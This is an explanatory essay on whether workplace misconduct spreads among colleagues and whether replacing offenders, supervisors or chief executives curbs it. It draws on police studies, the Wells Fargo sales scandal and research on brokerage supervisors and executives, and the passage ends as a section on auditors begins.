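PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* describes a study of about 35,000 officers and staff in London's Metropolitan Police between 2011 and 2014. The researchers followed people as they moved between groups and checked whether allegations against a group's existing members rose after someone with a bad record joined. They estimated that a 10% increase in colleagues' past misconduct raised an officer's own later misconduct by 8%. Ojmarrh Mitchell, a criminologist who wrote a commentary on the study, told PBS that the results point to a causal relationship.

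The effect in London is much larger than in Chicago. In the Chicago academy, a one-standard-deviation increase more than doubles the cohort's complaints, but it raised an officer's own complaints by only 5%. At that rate, a 10% increase in the cohort's complaints would raise the officer's own by about 0.5%, compared with 8% in London. I'd expect some difference, because the London study measured the influence of recent colleagues, while the Chicago study averaged the influence of former classmates over a whole career. The London estimate may also be too high. Transfers aren't random, and supervisors who know that an officer with a bad record is coming may watch the whole group more closely and record more allegations.

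Unlike the Chicago and London studies, *Is police misconduct contagious?* found no clear evidence in Dallas, Texas, that misconduct spreads between officers. It concludes that action against individual officers, including dismissal, may work, especially if it comes early. The Dallas and Chicago results may be compatible, because an effect as small as the Chicago academy's would be hard to detect in a smaller force, but a study would be much less likely to miss an effect as large as London's. Peer influence may differ in strength between police forces, and Frake and Harmon say their figures are unlikely to apply outside Chicago.

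Comparisons between cohorts also miss any misconduct that every cohort in a given year learns to accept, because the cohorts then don't differ from one another. *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Academy Socialization on Police Integrity* (2021) partly fills this gap. It surveyed 655 recruits at several American academies at the beginning and end of training. By the end, recruits saw misconduct, the code of silence (officers covering for one another) and rule-breaking for a supposedly noble cause as less serious. The shift was smaller where recruits had ethics training and larger where there was more unfair treatment within the organization.

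The survey measured opinions, not conduct, and the abstract mentions no comparison group of people who did not attend an academy. Recruits may also have rated the same acts as less serious because they had heard about worse ones. Still, if the change is real, a department that replaced its officers with new graduates would be hiring people who had become more tolerant of misconduct before they met most of their future colleagues.

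### When the offenders leave

Dimmock and colleagues measured what happened when offenders arrived in an office. Removing those offenders might not reverse the effect, because colleagues may already have picked up the habit. The evidence on Chicago sergeants is more hopeful, since most of a sergeant's influence on an officer ended when the officer moved on. Removing an offender probably does more good when colleagues were going along with him than when they had learned from him.

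Evidence of peer influence also doesn't prove that a practice would survive if everyone involved left. In all of these studies, newcomers worked or trained alongside the people who may have influenced them. Suppose one whole staff hands over to another, and the newcomers take on a fixed fraction of any misconduct above the normal rate. If the fraction is 0.8, roughly the London figure, 80% of the excess remains after one handover, about half after three and about a tenth after ten. If it is 0.05, roughly the figure for the Chicago academy, 5% remains after one handover. If the old staff leave before the new staff arrive, the fraction passed on by colleagues could be zero.

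## What happens when offenders are fired but sales targets and pay stay the same?

Newcomers can also start misconduct without learning it from colleagues if their targets are hard to meet honestly. In one well-documented case, Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, dismissed about 5,300 employees for improper sales between January 2011 and March 2016 but kept its sales targets in force.

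In September 2016, the bank settled with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the city of Los Angeles. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2016) describes how the bank opened deposit accounts for existing customers without their consent and funded them with the customers' own money. It also applied for credit cards in customers' names and enrolled people in online banking they hadn't asked for. According to the CFPB (2016), the bank's own analysis found more than two million accounts that customers may not have authorized. The penalties totaled $185 million.

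Most of the detail comes from Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four independent directors oversaw with the help of a law firm. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) calls this kind of report only nominally "independent". It notes that ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote, had recommended voting against all four directors. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argues that the report failed to get at the root causes. The directors had an interest in blaming managers who had already left, but they also blamed the sales system, which the board had overseen for years. The CFPB independently said that sales targets and pay had spurred the misconduct.

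### How the targets led to fake accounts

Leaders of the Community Bank, the division that ran Wells Fargo's branches, set yearly goals for the number of products each region had to sell. Staff called these "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Each region passed its goals down to branches and individual bankers. Reports called "Motivators" ranked districts, and bankers could check their own scorecards every day. The bank raised daily targets for its Jump into January campaign, and some staff held back accounts they had opened in December so that the sales would count towards the campaign.

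The bonuses were small. A banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the first quarter of 2012, and one who made 13 could earn $800. The extra $550 came to about $2 for each of roughly 250 additional sales.

The CFPB concluded that thousands of employees had enrolled customers without consent to earn this kind of pay. Wells Fargo's directors put more weight on fear. Employees who admitted misconduct usually blamed sales pressure and rarely mentioned bonuses, and many believed they could lose their jobs if they missed their goals. The directors acknowledge that this explanation may be partly self-serving, but the size of the bonuses supports it. Changing the bonus plan alone would probably not have been enough while bankers' ratings and promotions still depended on sales.

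The goals also became harder to meet honestly because each year's goal built on the previous year's sales, including the useless accounts. Suppose customers in a region want 900 new accounts a year and the goal is 1,000. To meet it, bankers open 100 accounts that nobody wants. If the next goal is 5% higher, at 1,050, and demand hasn't changed, they must open 150 unwanted accounts, an increase of 50%.

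The bank's checks on quality led to new kinds of cheating. Some accounts counted towards a banker's sales only if they held a deposit, so bankers moved money into them from the customer's other accounts, a practice known as simulated funding. The bank also surveyed customers about service. One branch manager falsified customers' phone numbers so the survey couldn't reach them, and told her staff to do the same.

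### Dismissals year after year

The table shows how many people lost their jobs over sales misconduct, based on several internal counts. Some counts include resignations, and the 2004 figure is a projection the bank made during that year.

| Year | Departures for sales misconduct |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 21 |
| 2004 | 223 |
| 2011 | 935 |
| 2012 | 1,142 |
| 2013 | About 1,000 |
| 2014 | 1,327 |
| 2015 | 960 |
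| January to May 2016 | 483 |

These numbers depend on how hard the bank looked for misconduct as well as how much there was. In late 2013, for example, it paused some of its monitoring because executives worried about how many people it was firing. The share of new accounts in which customers deposited money is a useful second measure because it doesn't depend on investigators. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, while dismissals were rising. Simulated funding would have inflated this measure, so the true decline may have been steeper.

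Most employees who left did so for reasons unrelated to misconduct. At least 30% of the Community Bank's employees left in every 12-month period from 2011 to 2015, and in one period 41% did. If everyone had been equally likely to leave, about one in six of the people employed at the start of 2011 would have remained five years later. The actual share was probably higher, because long-serving staff tend to leave less often. Still, the bank replaced a large part of its branch workforce while keeping the targets, and the misconduct continued, as the institution view predicts.

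The newcomers arrived a few at a time and worked alongside experienced staff, so this isn't a clean test. Some practices spread between colleagues. One branch manager on the East Coast, for example, had learned on the West Coast to present debit cards as if they came automatically with an account. The bank may also have kept hiring people who were comfortable with hard selling.

In 2002, investigators found that almost an entire branch in Colorado had cheated in a sales campaign. The bank's insurance against employee dishonesty normally required it to dismiss them all. Several people left, but the bank obtained an exception from the insurer because it would otherwise have lost most of the branch's tellers and bankers. In 2011, it dismissed 13 people at a branch in California. They wrote to the chief executive, John Stumpf, saying that their managers had condoned the practice and that it was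 going on across the Community Bank.

### "This is not systemic"

Stumpf learned in late 2013 that about 1,000 people a year, 1% of the Community Bank's staff, were losing their jobs over sales misconduct. He took this as good news because he thought it meant the other 99% were doing their jobs properly. In May 2015, after Los Angeles sued the bank, he wrote to a colleague, "This is not systemic." Matthew Raphaelson, who was responsible for the sales goals, found it "mind boggling" that a similar figure was so low.

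As the directors point out, the 1% included only people the bank had caught, and it was a new 1% each year. If the bank caught one offender in five, about 5% of staff would have been offending each year. Stumpf should also have been worried that the figure stayed steady. If the problem had been a few bad employees, firing them every year should have lowered the figure, unless the bank was hiring new ones just as fast.

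Firing 1% of staff would have had little effect even if those people were unusually prone to misconduct. Suppose they were five times as likely as the average employee to offend the next year, roughly what Egan and colleagues found for financial advisers with misconduct records. Replacing them with average employees would prevent about 4% of that year's cases. Slightly harder goals would cancel that gain if they made everyone just over 4% more likely to offend.

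Years earlier, in August 2004, a manager in the bank's investigations group had linked the cheating to the sales goals. The manager reported that employees felt they couldn't meet the goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. The manager recommended reducing or eliminating the goals, and noted that two other banks had greatly reduced dismissals for cheating after revising their incentives. The report went to the bank's chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and managers in the Community Bank, among others, but the directors found no evidence that anyone passed it further up. The same year, Carrie Tolstedt, who later ran the Community Bank, wrote to Stumpf that a bank that rewarded daily sales alone was "asking for trouble".

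In 2012, an internal team recommended that the bank stop raising sales goals, and regional managers complained that the goals were leading staff to open worthless accounts. Tolstedt's team thought the managers were bargaining for easier goals or covering for their own poor management. It lowered the goals slightly for 2013 and relied mainly on training, monitoring and dismissals. Blaming individuals helped delay a larger change to the goals until about 12 years after the investigator's report, as did the team's fear that easier goals would reduce profitable sales.

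The board might have intervened sooner if it had known how many people the bank was dismissing. In May 2015, managers told the board's risk committee about 230 dismissals, although the committee had asked for the total. The directors say they first heard the figure of 5,300 dismissals when the bank announced its settlements in September 2016.

### What changed, and when

The bank made several changes gradually before 2016. It lowered its sales goals modestly for 2013 and again for 2014, but they remained unachievable. It also stopped circulating the Motivator rankings in 2014 and put more resources into detecting misconduct.

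Then many changes came within a few months:

- In July 2016, Mary Mack replaced Tolstedt.
- In September, the bank settled with the regulators and Los Angeles.
- On October 1, it ended product sales goals in its branches.
- On October 12, Stumpf resigned and Tim Sloan, the chief operating officer, replaced him.
- By January 2017, branch staff had a new pay plan, with more base pay and bonuses for customer service.

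The bank also began to email customers when someone opened an account in their name, and it moved 4,100 risk staff out of the business divisions so they no longer reported to the managers they were checking. Wells Fargo (2017) reported more than $180 million in pay penalties for executives. The Federal Reserve limited the bank's total assets from 2018 until June 2025.

We can't tell how much each of the changes in late 2016 contributed. Researchers can give an AI model a sales target and change nothing else, but nobody can rerun the bank's history and change only the sales goals, without also replacing Stumpf with Sloan. The best argument that the goals mattered is that employees had much less to gain from a fake account once it no longer counted towards anything.

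The earlier years are more informative. Allegations of sales misconduct fell by about a third between the last quarter of 2013 and the first quarter of 2016, and the share of new accounts with a deposit rose above 95%. Stumpf and Tolstedt were in charge throughout, so some improvement was possible without replacing them. But the sales goals became easier at the same time as monitoring increased and the *Los Angeles Times* began reporting on the bank, so the data can't separate the effects of these changes.

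The bank had also changed chief executives once before without changing its approach to sales. When Norwest merged with Wells Fargo in 1998, Richard Kovacevich brought over its emphasis on selling each customer more products. Stumpf succeeded him in June 2007 and promoted the same strategy. From that quarter to the end of 2013, allegations per employee nearly tripled. This shows only that a new leader with the old strategy didn't help. Estimating how much chief executives matter in general would take statistical studies of many firms.

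Sloan was an insider too, having worked at the bank since 1987. In December 2013 he told the *Los Angeles Times* that he was "not aware of any overbearing sales culture". After he became chief executive, he said publicly that the bad practices had persisted because the bank had minimized the problem or failed to see how large it was.

The Federal Reserve's limit can't have caused the improvement up to 2016, because it began more than a year after the sales goals ended. We also can't tell from its removal which reform mattered most, because by 2025 the goals, the pay plan and the leaders of 2016 had all been gone for more than eight years.

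### Some managers were worse under the same targets

Every region had demanding goals, but some had far more misconduct than others. Through 2013, California and Arizona had considerably more suspected cases of simulated funding per employee than other states. California accounted for about 28% of all sales misconduct allegations, but the bank also had many employees there. Per employee, California was among the five worst states for these allegations but did not stand out.

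Shelley Freeman ran the Los Angeles region until 2009, and witnesses described her as an aggressive sales manager. During that time, customers there funded a smaller share of their new accounts than customers across the whole bank. After she left for Florida, the Los Angeles share rose above the bank's average. In Florida, the share was about 71% by September 2012, compared with about 77% for the whole bank. This resembles a very small movers design and suggests low-quality sales followed the manager, although Florida may already have been below average when she arrived.

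But her successor in Los Angeles, John Sotoodeh, was in charge when the region became the center of simulated funding. Consultants removed the suspected accounts to check whether fake deposits explained the region's better figures, and the improvement remained. The new manager seems to have improved the quality of most sales without preventing a serious kind of fraud. Similarly, Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast from 2010, repeatedly argued for lower goals, yet her region continued to have an unusually large number of violations.

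In Arizona, Pam Conboy took her region from last to first in the sales rankings within two years, partly through intense pressure. Witnesses said she or some of her subordinates encouraged bankers to sell duplicate accounts that customers didn't need. Tolstedt treated Conboy as a model, had her present her methods at a leadership conference in 2010, and sent other managers to study them. Conboy probably made things worse in Arizona, but head office spread her methods to other regions.

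The directors dismissed Freeman and Conboy in February 2017 and gave credit to managers who had challenged the goals. This seems reasonable, since the targets encouraged misconduct in every region and some managers added to it. Dismissing the worst managers earlier might have done more good than dismissing the same number of tellers, because each manager put pressure on many people. Yet between 2011 and 2015, only nine employees above branch manager lost their jobs or resigned after an investigation of sales misconduct.

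### If a police force could replace its worst officers

Wells Fargo replaced the employees it caught with whoever it could hire. In theory, an organization could do better by identifying its worst employees early and replacing them with average ones. *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated* (Chalfin and Kaplan, 2020) estimates how much this would have helped in Chicago.

The researchers ranked about 3,400 officers, hired between 2000 and 2007, by the number of complaints they drew in their first 18 months, when they were on probation. They then simulated replacing those with the most complaints with officers drawn at random from the middle fifth of the ranking, and compared the number of complaints over the next ten years. In another version, they ranked officers on their first five years and compared complaints over the remaining six and a half.

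| Share of officers replaced | Fall in use-of-force complaints, ranking on 18 months | Fall in use-of-force complaints, ranking on five years |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| Worst 2% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Worst 5% | 4.2% | 11.6% |
| Worst 10% | 6.0% | 16.5% |

Replacing the worst 10% of officers reduced complaints of all kinds by 4.7% or 13.2%. In the published version, *How many complaints against police officers can be abated*, Chalfin and Kaplan (2021) put the resulting fall in use of force at 4–6%. Five years of records predict misconduct better, but by then the officers have had longer to do harm and are harder to dismiss. Even replacing 10% is far beyond normal practice. Chicago dismisses fewer than 0.2% of its officers a year, so dismissing 10% would take at least 50 years at the current rate.

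Chance can explain much of the concentration in use-of-force complaints that makes the estimates seem low. From 2012 to 2017, the worst 2% of officers accounted for 26% of these complaints. But there were only 2,566 complaints among 11,283 officers, so a few officers would have had several by chance. When Chalfin and Kaplan assigned the complaints to officers at random, the top 2% still had 18%. Complaints due to chance also don't predict later ones, and only about 7% of the officers in the worst 2% during probation were in the worst 2% over the following decade.

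Replacing officers reduces total complaints by a fraction equal to *k*(*t* − *r*)/*m*, where *k* is the share of officers replaced, *t* is the average number of later complaints against those officers, *r* is the average against their replacements, and *m* is the average for all officers. A 6% reduction from replacing 10% of officers therefore means that *t* exceeds *r* by 60% of *m*. That is a real difference, but the total falls by only 6% because 10% of officers is a small part of the force. Officers at the 90th percentile for early use-of-force complaints drew 2.76 complaints each over the next ten years, compared with 1.67 for the median officer.

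The calculation assumes that replacements would behave like the department's average officers, with the same training and supervision, so it estimates the effect of changing the people while keeping the institution. If some officers draw complaints because they work difficult beats, their replacements would also draw more than the average officer, and complaints would fall by less than estimated. Chalfin and Kaplan acknowledge that they didn't account for officers' assignments, which makes their estimates optimistic in this respect.

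In other respects, the estimates may be too low. They leave out any deterrent effect on officers who see colleagues dismissed, and they treat officers as independent of one another. Northwestern University's *Chicago police data study yields index for identifying networks of criminal cops* (2022) describes research on "crews" of officers, who make up less than 4% of the force but account for about 25% of use-of-force complaints. Breaking up a crew might prevent more complaints than removing the same number of unconnected officers. But the 25% is a share of past complaints, and the department might not have been able to identify the crews in advance. Andrew Papachristos, who led that research, also co-wrote a reply to Chalfin and Kaplan, *Bad apples and incredible certitude* (Sierra-Arévalo and Papachristos, 2021).

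Replacing a few officers looks more worthwhile when the benefit is measured in money. Research summarized by the American Economic Association found that Chicago would have saved more than $6 million in payouts between 2009 and 2014 by replacing the worst 1% of officers, 120 people, with average ones. The worst officers generated about four times the damages in civil rights lawsuits. If that means four times the average, replacing them would have cut total damages by about 3%. That is a worthwhile saving from replacing 120 people, but still consistent with Chalfin and Kaplan's view that most of the problem would remain.

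At Wells Fargo, even an average replacement might have been no better than the banker who was fired, because the average employee's conduct seems to have been getting worse. Allegations per employee nearly tripled between 2007 and the end of 2013. A banker dismissed in 2007 who was twice as likely as colleagues to face an allegation would still have been less likely to face one than the average banker at the end of 2013. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, but the sales goals had also become harder to meet.

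## Does replacing a supervisor or chief executive change how a firm behaves?

Some Wells Fargo regions had far more misconduct than others under the same sales goals, and the people running them seem to be part of the reason. But a few regions at one bank can't show how much managers matter in general. To measure that, researchers have followed thousands of managers from one employer to the next, including many who supervise financial advisers.

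### How to separate a supervisor from a firm

If a branch with a lot of misconduct belongs to a firm with a lot of misconduct, either the supervisor or the firm could be responsible. In *The effect of supervisors on employee misconduct*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2024) tried to separate the two at American brokerages. They used a method that the economists John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis published in 1999 to study how far high pay depends on the worker and how far on the employer. Applied to misconduct, the model is:

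branch misconduct rate = supervisor effect + firm effect + controls + chance

Each supervisor has one fixed effect, which stays the same at every firm, and each firm has one fixed effect, which is the same for all its supervisors. The controls include branch size, staff experience and conditions in each city in each year.

The method can separate a firm's effect from its supervisors' effects only if some supervisors change firms. If nobody ever moved, a researcher could add 0.1 percentage points to a firm's effect, subtract 0.1 from the effect of each of its supervisors, and fit the data equally well. Supervisors who have worked at two firms make it possible to compare those firms.

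The working paper *Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) illustrates this with three supervisors and two firms. The table shows misconduct rates at the supervisors' branches. Italics mark the rates the model implies for supervisors at firms where they never worked.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor 1** | 0.60% | *0.85%* |
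| **Supervisor 2** | *0.25%* | 0.50% |
| **Supervisor 3** | 0.75% | 1.00% |

Supervisor 3 worked at both firms and had a rate 0.25 points higher at firm B, so the model estimates firm B's effect to be 0.25 points higher than firm A's. Supervisors 1 and 2 have similar raw rates, but the model rates supervisor 2 much better because that supervisor had the lower rate despite working at firm B, the worse firm.

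These estimates assume that the two effects add up, so that moving to firm B raises every supervisor's rate by the same 0.25 points. On the mixed view, that is wrong because a supervisor who ignores forged signatures does little harm at a firm where nobody has a reason to forge them. The model also assumes that supervisors don't change firms just as misconduct is about to rise or fall for some other reason.

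### How much supervisors explain

Kowaleski and colleagues used FINRA's records for 2007 to 2017, which cover 137,122 supervisors at 13,644 firms. They defined a supervisor as anyone who had passed the Series 24 exam, which qualifies people to manage a branch. Just over half of these supervisors changed firms during the period. On average, 1.0% of a branch's staff received a new misconduct entry each year, based on the same six categories that Egan and colleagues used.

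The published paper reports that individual supervisors explain about twice as much of the variation in branch misconduct as firms do. In the working paper, the full model explains about a third of the variation (R-squared of 0.336). Supervisors account for 16 percentage points of the total variation and firms for 7, although the working paper's introduction describes these as increases of 16% and 7%.

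The ratio between the two contributions varied from test to test.

| Test | Variation explained by supervisors, as a multiple of that explained by firms |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.3 |
| Leaving out misconduct by the supervisors themselves | 1.4 |
| Letting each firm's effect change every year | About 1.0 |
| Supervisors who changed firms after their branch closed | 2.1 |
| The same, counting only moves to another state | 1.2 |
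| The same, counting only branches with no recent misconduct or complaints | More than 2.3 |

Letting the firm's effect change every year makes the firm look more important, because the effect then includes new pay plans, compliance budgets and changes of strategy. In this test, the firms' contribution rose to 0.17 and the supervisors' stayed at 0.16. Kowaleski and colleagues treat this as their most conservative estimate, and it still implies that who runs a branch matters about as much as which firm owns it.

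The tests on branch closures address the possibility that supervisors move for reasons related to misconduct. A firm that dislikes misconduct may dismiss a lax supervisor, who then finds work at a more tolerant firm. The two firms' misconduct rates will differ partly because of that tolerance, and Kowaleski and colleagues argue that such moves make firms look more important than they are. When a branch closes, its supervisor has to leave whatever the branch's record. Closures therefore deal with why supervisors leave, but the supervisor and the next employer still choose each other.

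### How much of this is luck?

Chance probably inflates the supervisors' contribution. The model has about ten times as many supervisors as firms, and each extra term fits a little more random variation. There are about 395,000 branch-years with an average of 3.2 supervisors each, or roughly 1.26 million observations. Even if misconduct struck entirely at random, the 137,122 supervisor terms would account for around 11% of the variation and the firm terms for only about 1%. Subtracting these amounts from the supervisors' 0.16 and the firms' 0.07 leaves the two roughly equal. This correction is crude, because supervisors at the same branch share the same misconduct rate, but it suggests that the true ratio of the supervisors' contribution to the firms' could be well below two.

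Kowaleski and colleagues checked whether their result was due to the number of supervisors. They dropped half of the supervisors at random, and the ratio still averaged about 2.0. However, this also removes those supervisors' observations, so the remaining supervisor terms can fit about as much chance variation as before. In another check, supervisors explained less of the variation in branch size than firms did. This is reassuring about the method in general, but branch size depends much less on luck than misconduct does.

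Kowaleski and colleagues compared misconduct at branches in the two years before and the two years after a new supervisor arrived. They divided the new supervisors by whether misconduct at their previous branch had been above or below the median. Misconduct rose at branches that hired from the above-median group and did not rise at the others. The difference was 0.1 percentage points, or a tenth of the average rate.

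In a company with 200 branches of average size, about 16 people each, that would mean roughly 36 cases a year instead of 33. Supervisors probably differ by more than this, because a branch's past rate is a noisy measure and some in the worse group were just unlucky. But a firm that recruits by track record has the same noisy information, so it shouldn't expect a much larger benefit.

In their merger study, Dimmock and colleagues found that a supervisor's own misconduct record made no clear difference to the advisers who joined the branch. This is compatible with the evidence that supervisors matter, because a personal record is a weak guide to how someone supervises, and only 5% of supervisors had one when they qualified. Kowaleski and colleagues found that branches run by supervisors with a record were about 0.29 standard deviations worse, but Dimmock and colleagues studied far fewer branches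 and could easily have missed a difference of that size. They also controlled for the records of an adviser's other colleagues, which would hide any harm the supervisor had done by hiring them.

### Distant branches and weak controls

Supervisors matter more at branches that head office monitors less closely. At branches more than 500 miles from headquarters, supervisors explained over nine times as much variation as firms did, compared with 1.7 times at closer branches. The exact ratios are doubtful for the reasons above, but the published paper reports that supervisors' influence declined after firms made major improvements to their internal controls. Replacing a bad supervisor should do the most good at a remote branch of a firm with weak controls. A firm that can't tell which supervisors are bad may do better to strengthen its controls.

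A new supervisor can also change who else works at the branch. Supervisors explained about six times as much variation as firms did in the share of recruits with misconduct records, and 8.5 times as much in the share of leavers with such records. Part of the apparent effect of replacing a supervisor may therefore come from other changes in staff.

Firms may be able to improve supervisors without replacing them. Many supervisors take the Series 66, an exam for investment advisers. Rules and ethics made up 80% of the exam until 2010, then 50%. Walsh reports in *In financial services, branch managers are a powerful predictor of fraud* that supervisors who had taken the pre-2010 exam had a fifth less misconduct at their branches than others at the same firm at the same time. Older supervisors were more likely to have taken that exam, but the researchers adjusted for experience. The exam affected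 only the conduct of junior staff, much as Chicago's sergeants had the most influence on new officers.

### Chief executives and finance chiefs

A chief executive has more power than a branch supervisor but is further from most of the misconduct. Kutter's doctoral dissertation, *Three Essays on Misconduct and Reporting Outcomes* (2022), used Abowd and colleagues' method to measure how much chief executives affect misconduct. The data covered 28,590 violations for which US federal agencies penalized 772 listed firms a total of $57 billion between 2000 and 2018. About two-thirds of the violations concerned workplace safety.

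Kutter's method relies on chief executives who move between firms, so Kutter could estimate their effects at only 272 firms. These firms had 626 chief executives, of whom 149 had run more than one firm in the data. Chief executives accounted for 56% to 65% of the explained variation, depending on whether Kutter measured the likelihood, number or cost of violations. The firms accounted for about 34% of the explained variation in likelihood.

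The effect of chief executives was weaker for financial offences and not significant for accounting fraud and other securities violations. It would be strange if chief executives had more influence over factory safety than over the company's accounts, and there may have been too few financial cases to measure the effect reliably. Financial offences made up about 2% of the violations, or some 550 cases, partly because the SEC completes about 1,000 investigations a year while the workplace safety regulator completes more than 80,000.

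In a second essay, Kutter and Katharina Weiß studied misreporting more directly, using companies' corrections to their published accounts and SEC enforcement actions from 1995 to 2016. Finance chiefs accounted for 43% of the explained variation and chief executives for 27%, but these figures come from separate samples, so they aren't shares of one total. Among misstatements that appeared intentional, chief executives had no clear effect beyond that of the finance chief. A board that dismisses only the chief executive after an accounting scandal may therefore keep the executive who had more influence on the misreporting.

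Boards usually look for a chief executive who can improve the company's results, but hiring one won't necessarily reduce misconduct. Kutter measured chief executives' ability based on how much revenue their firms generated from their resources. Firms with more able chief executives had more safety, employment and environmental violations, though not more financial ones. The difference was small. Among firms with at least one violation of any kind, having a chief executive one standard deviation above average in ability was associated with about 2% more violations and 9% higher penalties.

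### A new leader may only reflect the board's plans

Suppose a board decides to spend more on safety and hires a chief executive who is known for it. Violations fall, and the drop appears in a statistical model as an effect of the new chief executive. But the board might have achieved the same result by giving the previous chief executive a bigger safety budget.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, tested this idea using departures that had little to do with the firm's plans, such as deaths, illness and ordinary retirements. If chief executives had strong personal styles, company policies should have changed more than usual after these departures. Fee and colleagues found no such increase, but they did find unusually large changes after other departures, in which the board was more likely to have wanted a change.

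However, the changes after those other departures were larger when the firm probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues take this as a sign that chief executives affect policy and that boards choose them with those effects in mind. On this account, replacing a chief executive can help if the board has decided to run the firm differently and picks someone to do it. Replacing one to satisfy the public, with no change of plan, would probably achieve much less.

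Fee and colleagues also found that executives did not appear to carry their styles from one employer to another, and they argue that the standard F-test is the wrong way to look for such styles. Researchers use this test to check whether the differences between executives are larger than chance would produce. It can mislead when a firm's behaviour changes gradually for other reasons. Suppose accidents at a factory fall by one a year, from ten to one, as the firm replaces old machinery. If the chief executive changes halfway through, the first executive averages eight accidents a year and the second three, although neither caused the decline. Kutter's main results and part of Kowaleski and colleagues' case rely on this test.

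Kutter tried to address the objection by studying chief executives who had taken over after a death, health problems or a voluntary retirement. Among these, more able chief executives still had more non-financial violations. But as Kutter acknowledges, the board chooses the successor even after a sudden death, so only the departure is accidental. Fee and colleagues, however, studied company policy in general, and a chief executive might have more personal influence over misconduct than over, say, how much the company borrows. Nobody has shown this, so Kutter's figures are better read as an upper limit on how much changing the chief executive could affect misconduct.

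The objection is less damaging to the research on supervisors. A firm has many supervisors at once, so Kowaleski and colleagues could compare supervisors at the same firm in the same year, which removes the effect of any change of direction at head office. Researchers can't do this for chief executives, because a firm has only one at a time.

### Price-fixers and banks under new management

If a firm's leaders are the main cause of its misconduct, its conduct should improve when they leave. Simpson and Koper (1997), in *The changing of the guard*, examined this using reported antitrust offences (price-fixing and other illegal ways of limiting competition) at 43 manufacturing companies over 22 years. Companies that had offended before were more likely to offend again, but offending generally fell after a change in top management. This suggests that the persistence was at least partly due to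 the people in charge.

Regression to the mean might explain part of the fall, and so might a prosecution that led the company to replace its managers. It made no difference whether the new leaders came from inside or outside the company. If insiders had absorbed the company's bad habits on the way up, outsiders should have done better. Simpson and Koper also found more offences at companies with "product dominant" strategies, meaning companies that get most of their revenue from one product line. A new leader may well keep the old strategy.

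Research on banks gives more reason to doubt that a new leader is enough to change how a firm behaves. In *This Time Is the Same*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011) compared how 347 American banks fared in the financial crisis that followed Russia's default in 1998 and the one that began in 2007. They measured bank failures and losses in share value, not misconduct, but their results are relevant because they show whether an organization's willingness to take risks persists after its leader changes.

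Banks that suffered more in the 1998 crisis generally also suffered more in the crisis that began in 2007. Each additional percentage point that a bank's shares lost in 1998 was associated with a further loss of about 0.66 points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. A bank whose shares had done one standard deviation worse in 1998 was about five percentage points more likely to fail, compared with an average failure rate of 7.5%. Lehman Brothers collapsed six months after its chief executive, who had also been in charge in 1998, claimed in March 2008 that the firm had learned from the earlier crisis and become more careful.

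Only 43% of the banks had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found no significant difference between these banks and the others in how strongly poor performance in the first crisis predicted poor performance in the second. Leaders may still have mattered, because the test could have missed a modest difference, and a risk-taking bank may keep hiring chief executives who favor risk.

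The banks that did badly in both crises had borrowed more, relied more on short-term funding and grown faster beforehand than other banks. In 2006, short-term funding made up 18% of their liabilities, compared with 8.5% at other banks. These differences explained only part of the link between banks' performance in the two crises. Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2012), summarizing the published paper, says the findings are consistent with a persistent risk culture or business model. Either could persist under a new chief executive who did not want to change it.

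The persistence was far from complete. Fifty-one banks were in the worst third in both crises, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The link held only for banks above the median size. Fahlenbrach and colleagues suggest that a large bank's business model may be harder to change, or that large banks expected the government to rescue them and saw less need to change. They also acknowledge that some banks may have learned from 1998 and bought assets that looked safer but did unexpectedly badly.

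Kutter's results and the bank study measure different things, which may be why they seem to conflict. A chief executive can cut a maintenance budget within a year, and accidents may soon follow. Replacing a bank's short-term borrowing with customer deposits takes much longer and may reduce profits in good years. A new leader may therefore have less effect on a problem when its cause is a basic part of how the firm does business.

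### Which leaders do firms replace?

Most chief executives keep their jobs when their company is prosecuted. *Do Heads Roll?* (Garrett, Li and Rajgopal, 2018) studied 109 public companies that settled federal criminal cases between 2000 and 2014. Only 25 replaced their chief executive in the year of the settlement, though this rate was significantly higher than at other companies. At companies that kept their chief executive, bonuses rose sharply that year. Few settlements required a company to replace its chief executive. Settlements that dealt with pay usually covered lower-level employees.

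Senior people also get lighter punishment inside companies. In *Who Pays for White-Collar Crime?*, Healy and Serafeim (2016) analysed a global survey of 667 companies that had discovered white-collar crime. The companies dismissed the main offender in 78% of cases. Punishments were milder for senior men, though not for senior women, and senior offenders received milder punishments where the company had found several crimes. Widespread crime is a reason to suspect the people in charge, so these companies may have been most lenient where replacing a senior person would have helped most.

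Healy and Serafeim also describe a company that did replace its leaders. In 2011, the private equity firm Altor bought Norsk Gjenvinning, Norway's largest waste management company, and replaced its chief executive. The new owners discovered theft, accounting fraud and illegal dumping of hazardous waste. Many employees had known about these crimes, but nobody would act, partly because the offenders had close ties to valuable customers. As a result of the investigation, the company dismissed more than half of its line managers, and many other senior managers left voluntarily. Some of those dismissed took customers with them, and revenue fell at first. Over time, violations fell sharply and profits improved.

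All three views predict that result, because the company changed its owner, its chief executive, most of its line managers and its tolerance of crime in quick succession. But the new chief executive's account suggests that the staff were not the main problem. He observed that many employees had not wanted to take part in the crimes but had seen their managers tolerate such behavior.

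## Does replacing the auditor make company accounts more honest?

A company can also replace its auditor, the outsider who checks its managers' figures. Listed companies publish accounts every year, and an independent accounting firm examines them for serious misstatements, accidental or deliberate. The lead auditor, called the audit partner, directs the team and decides whether to accept the company's figures or insist on changes.

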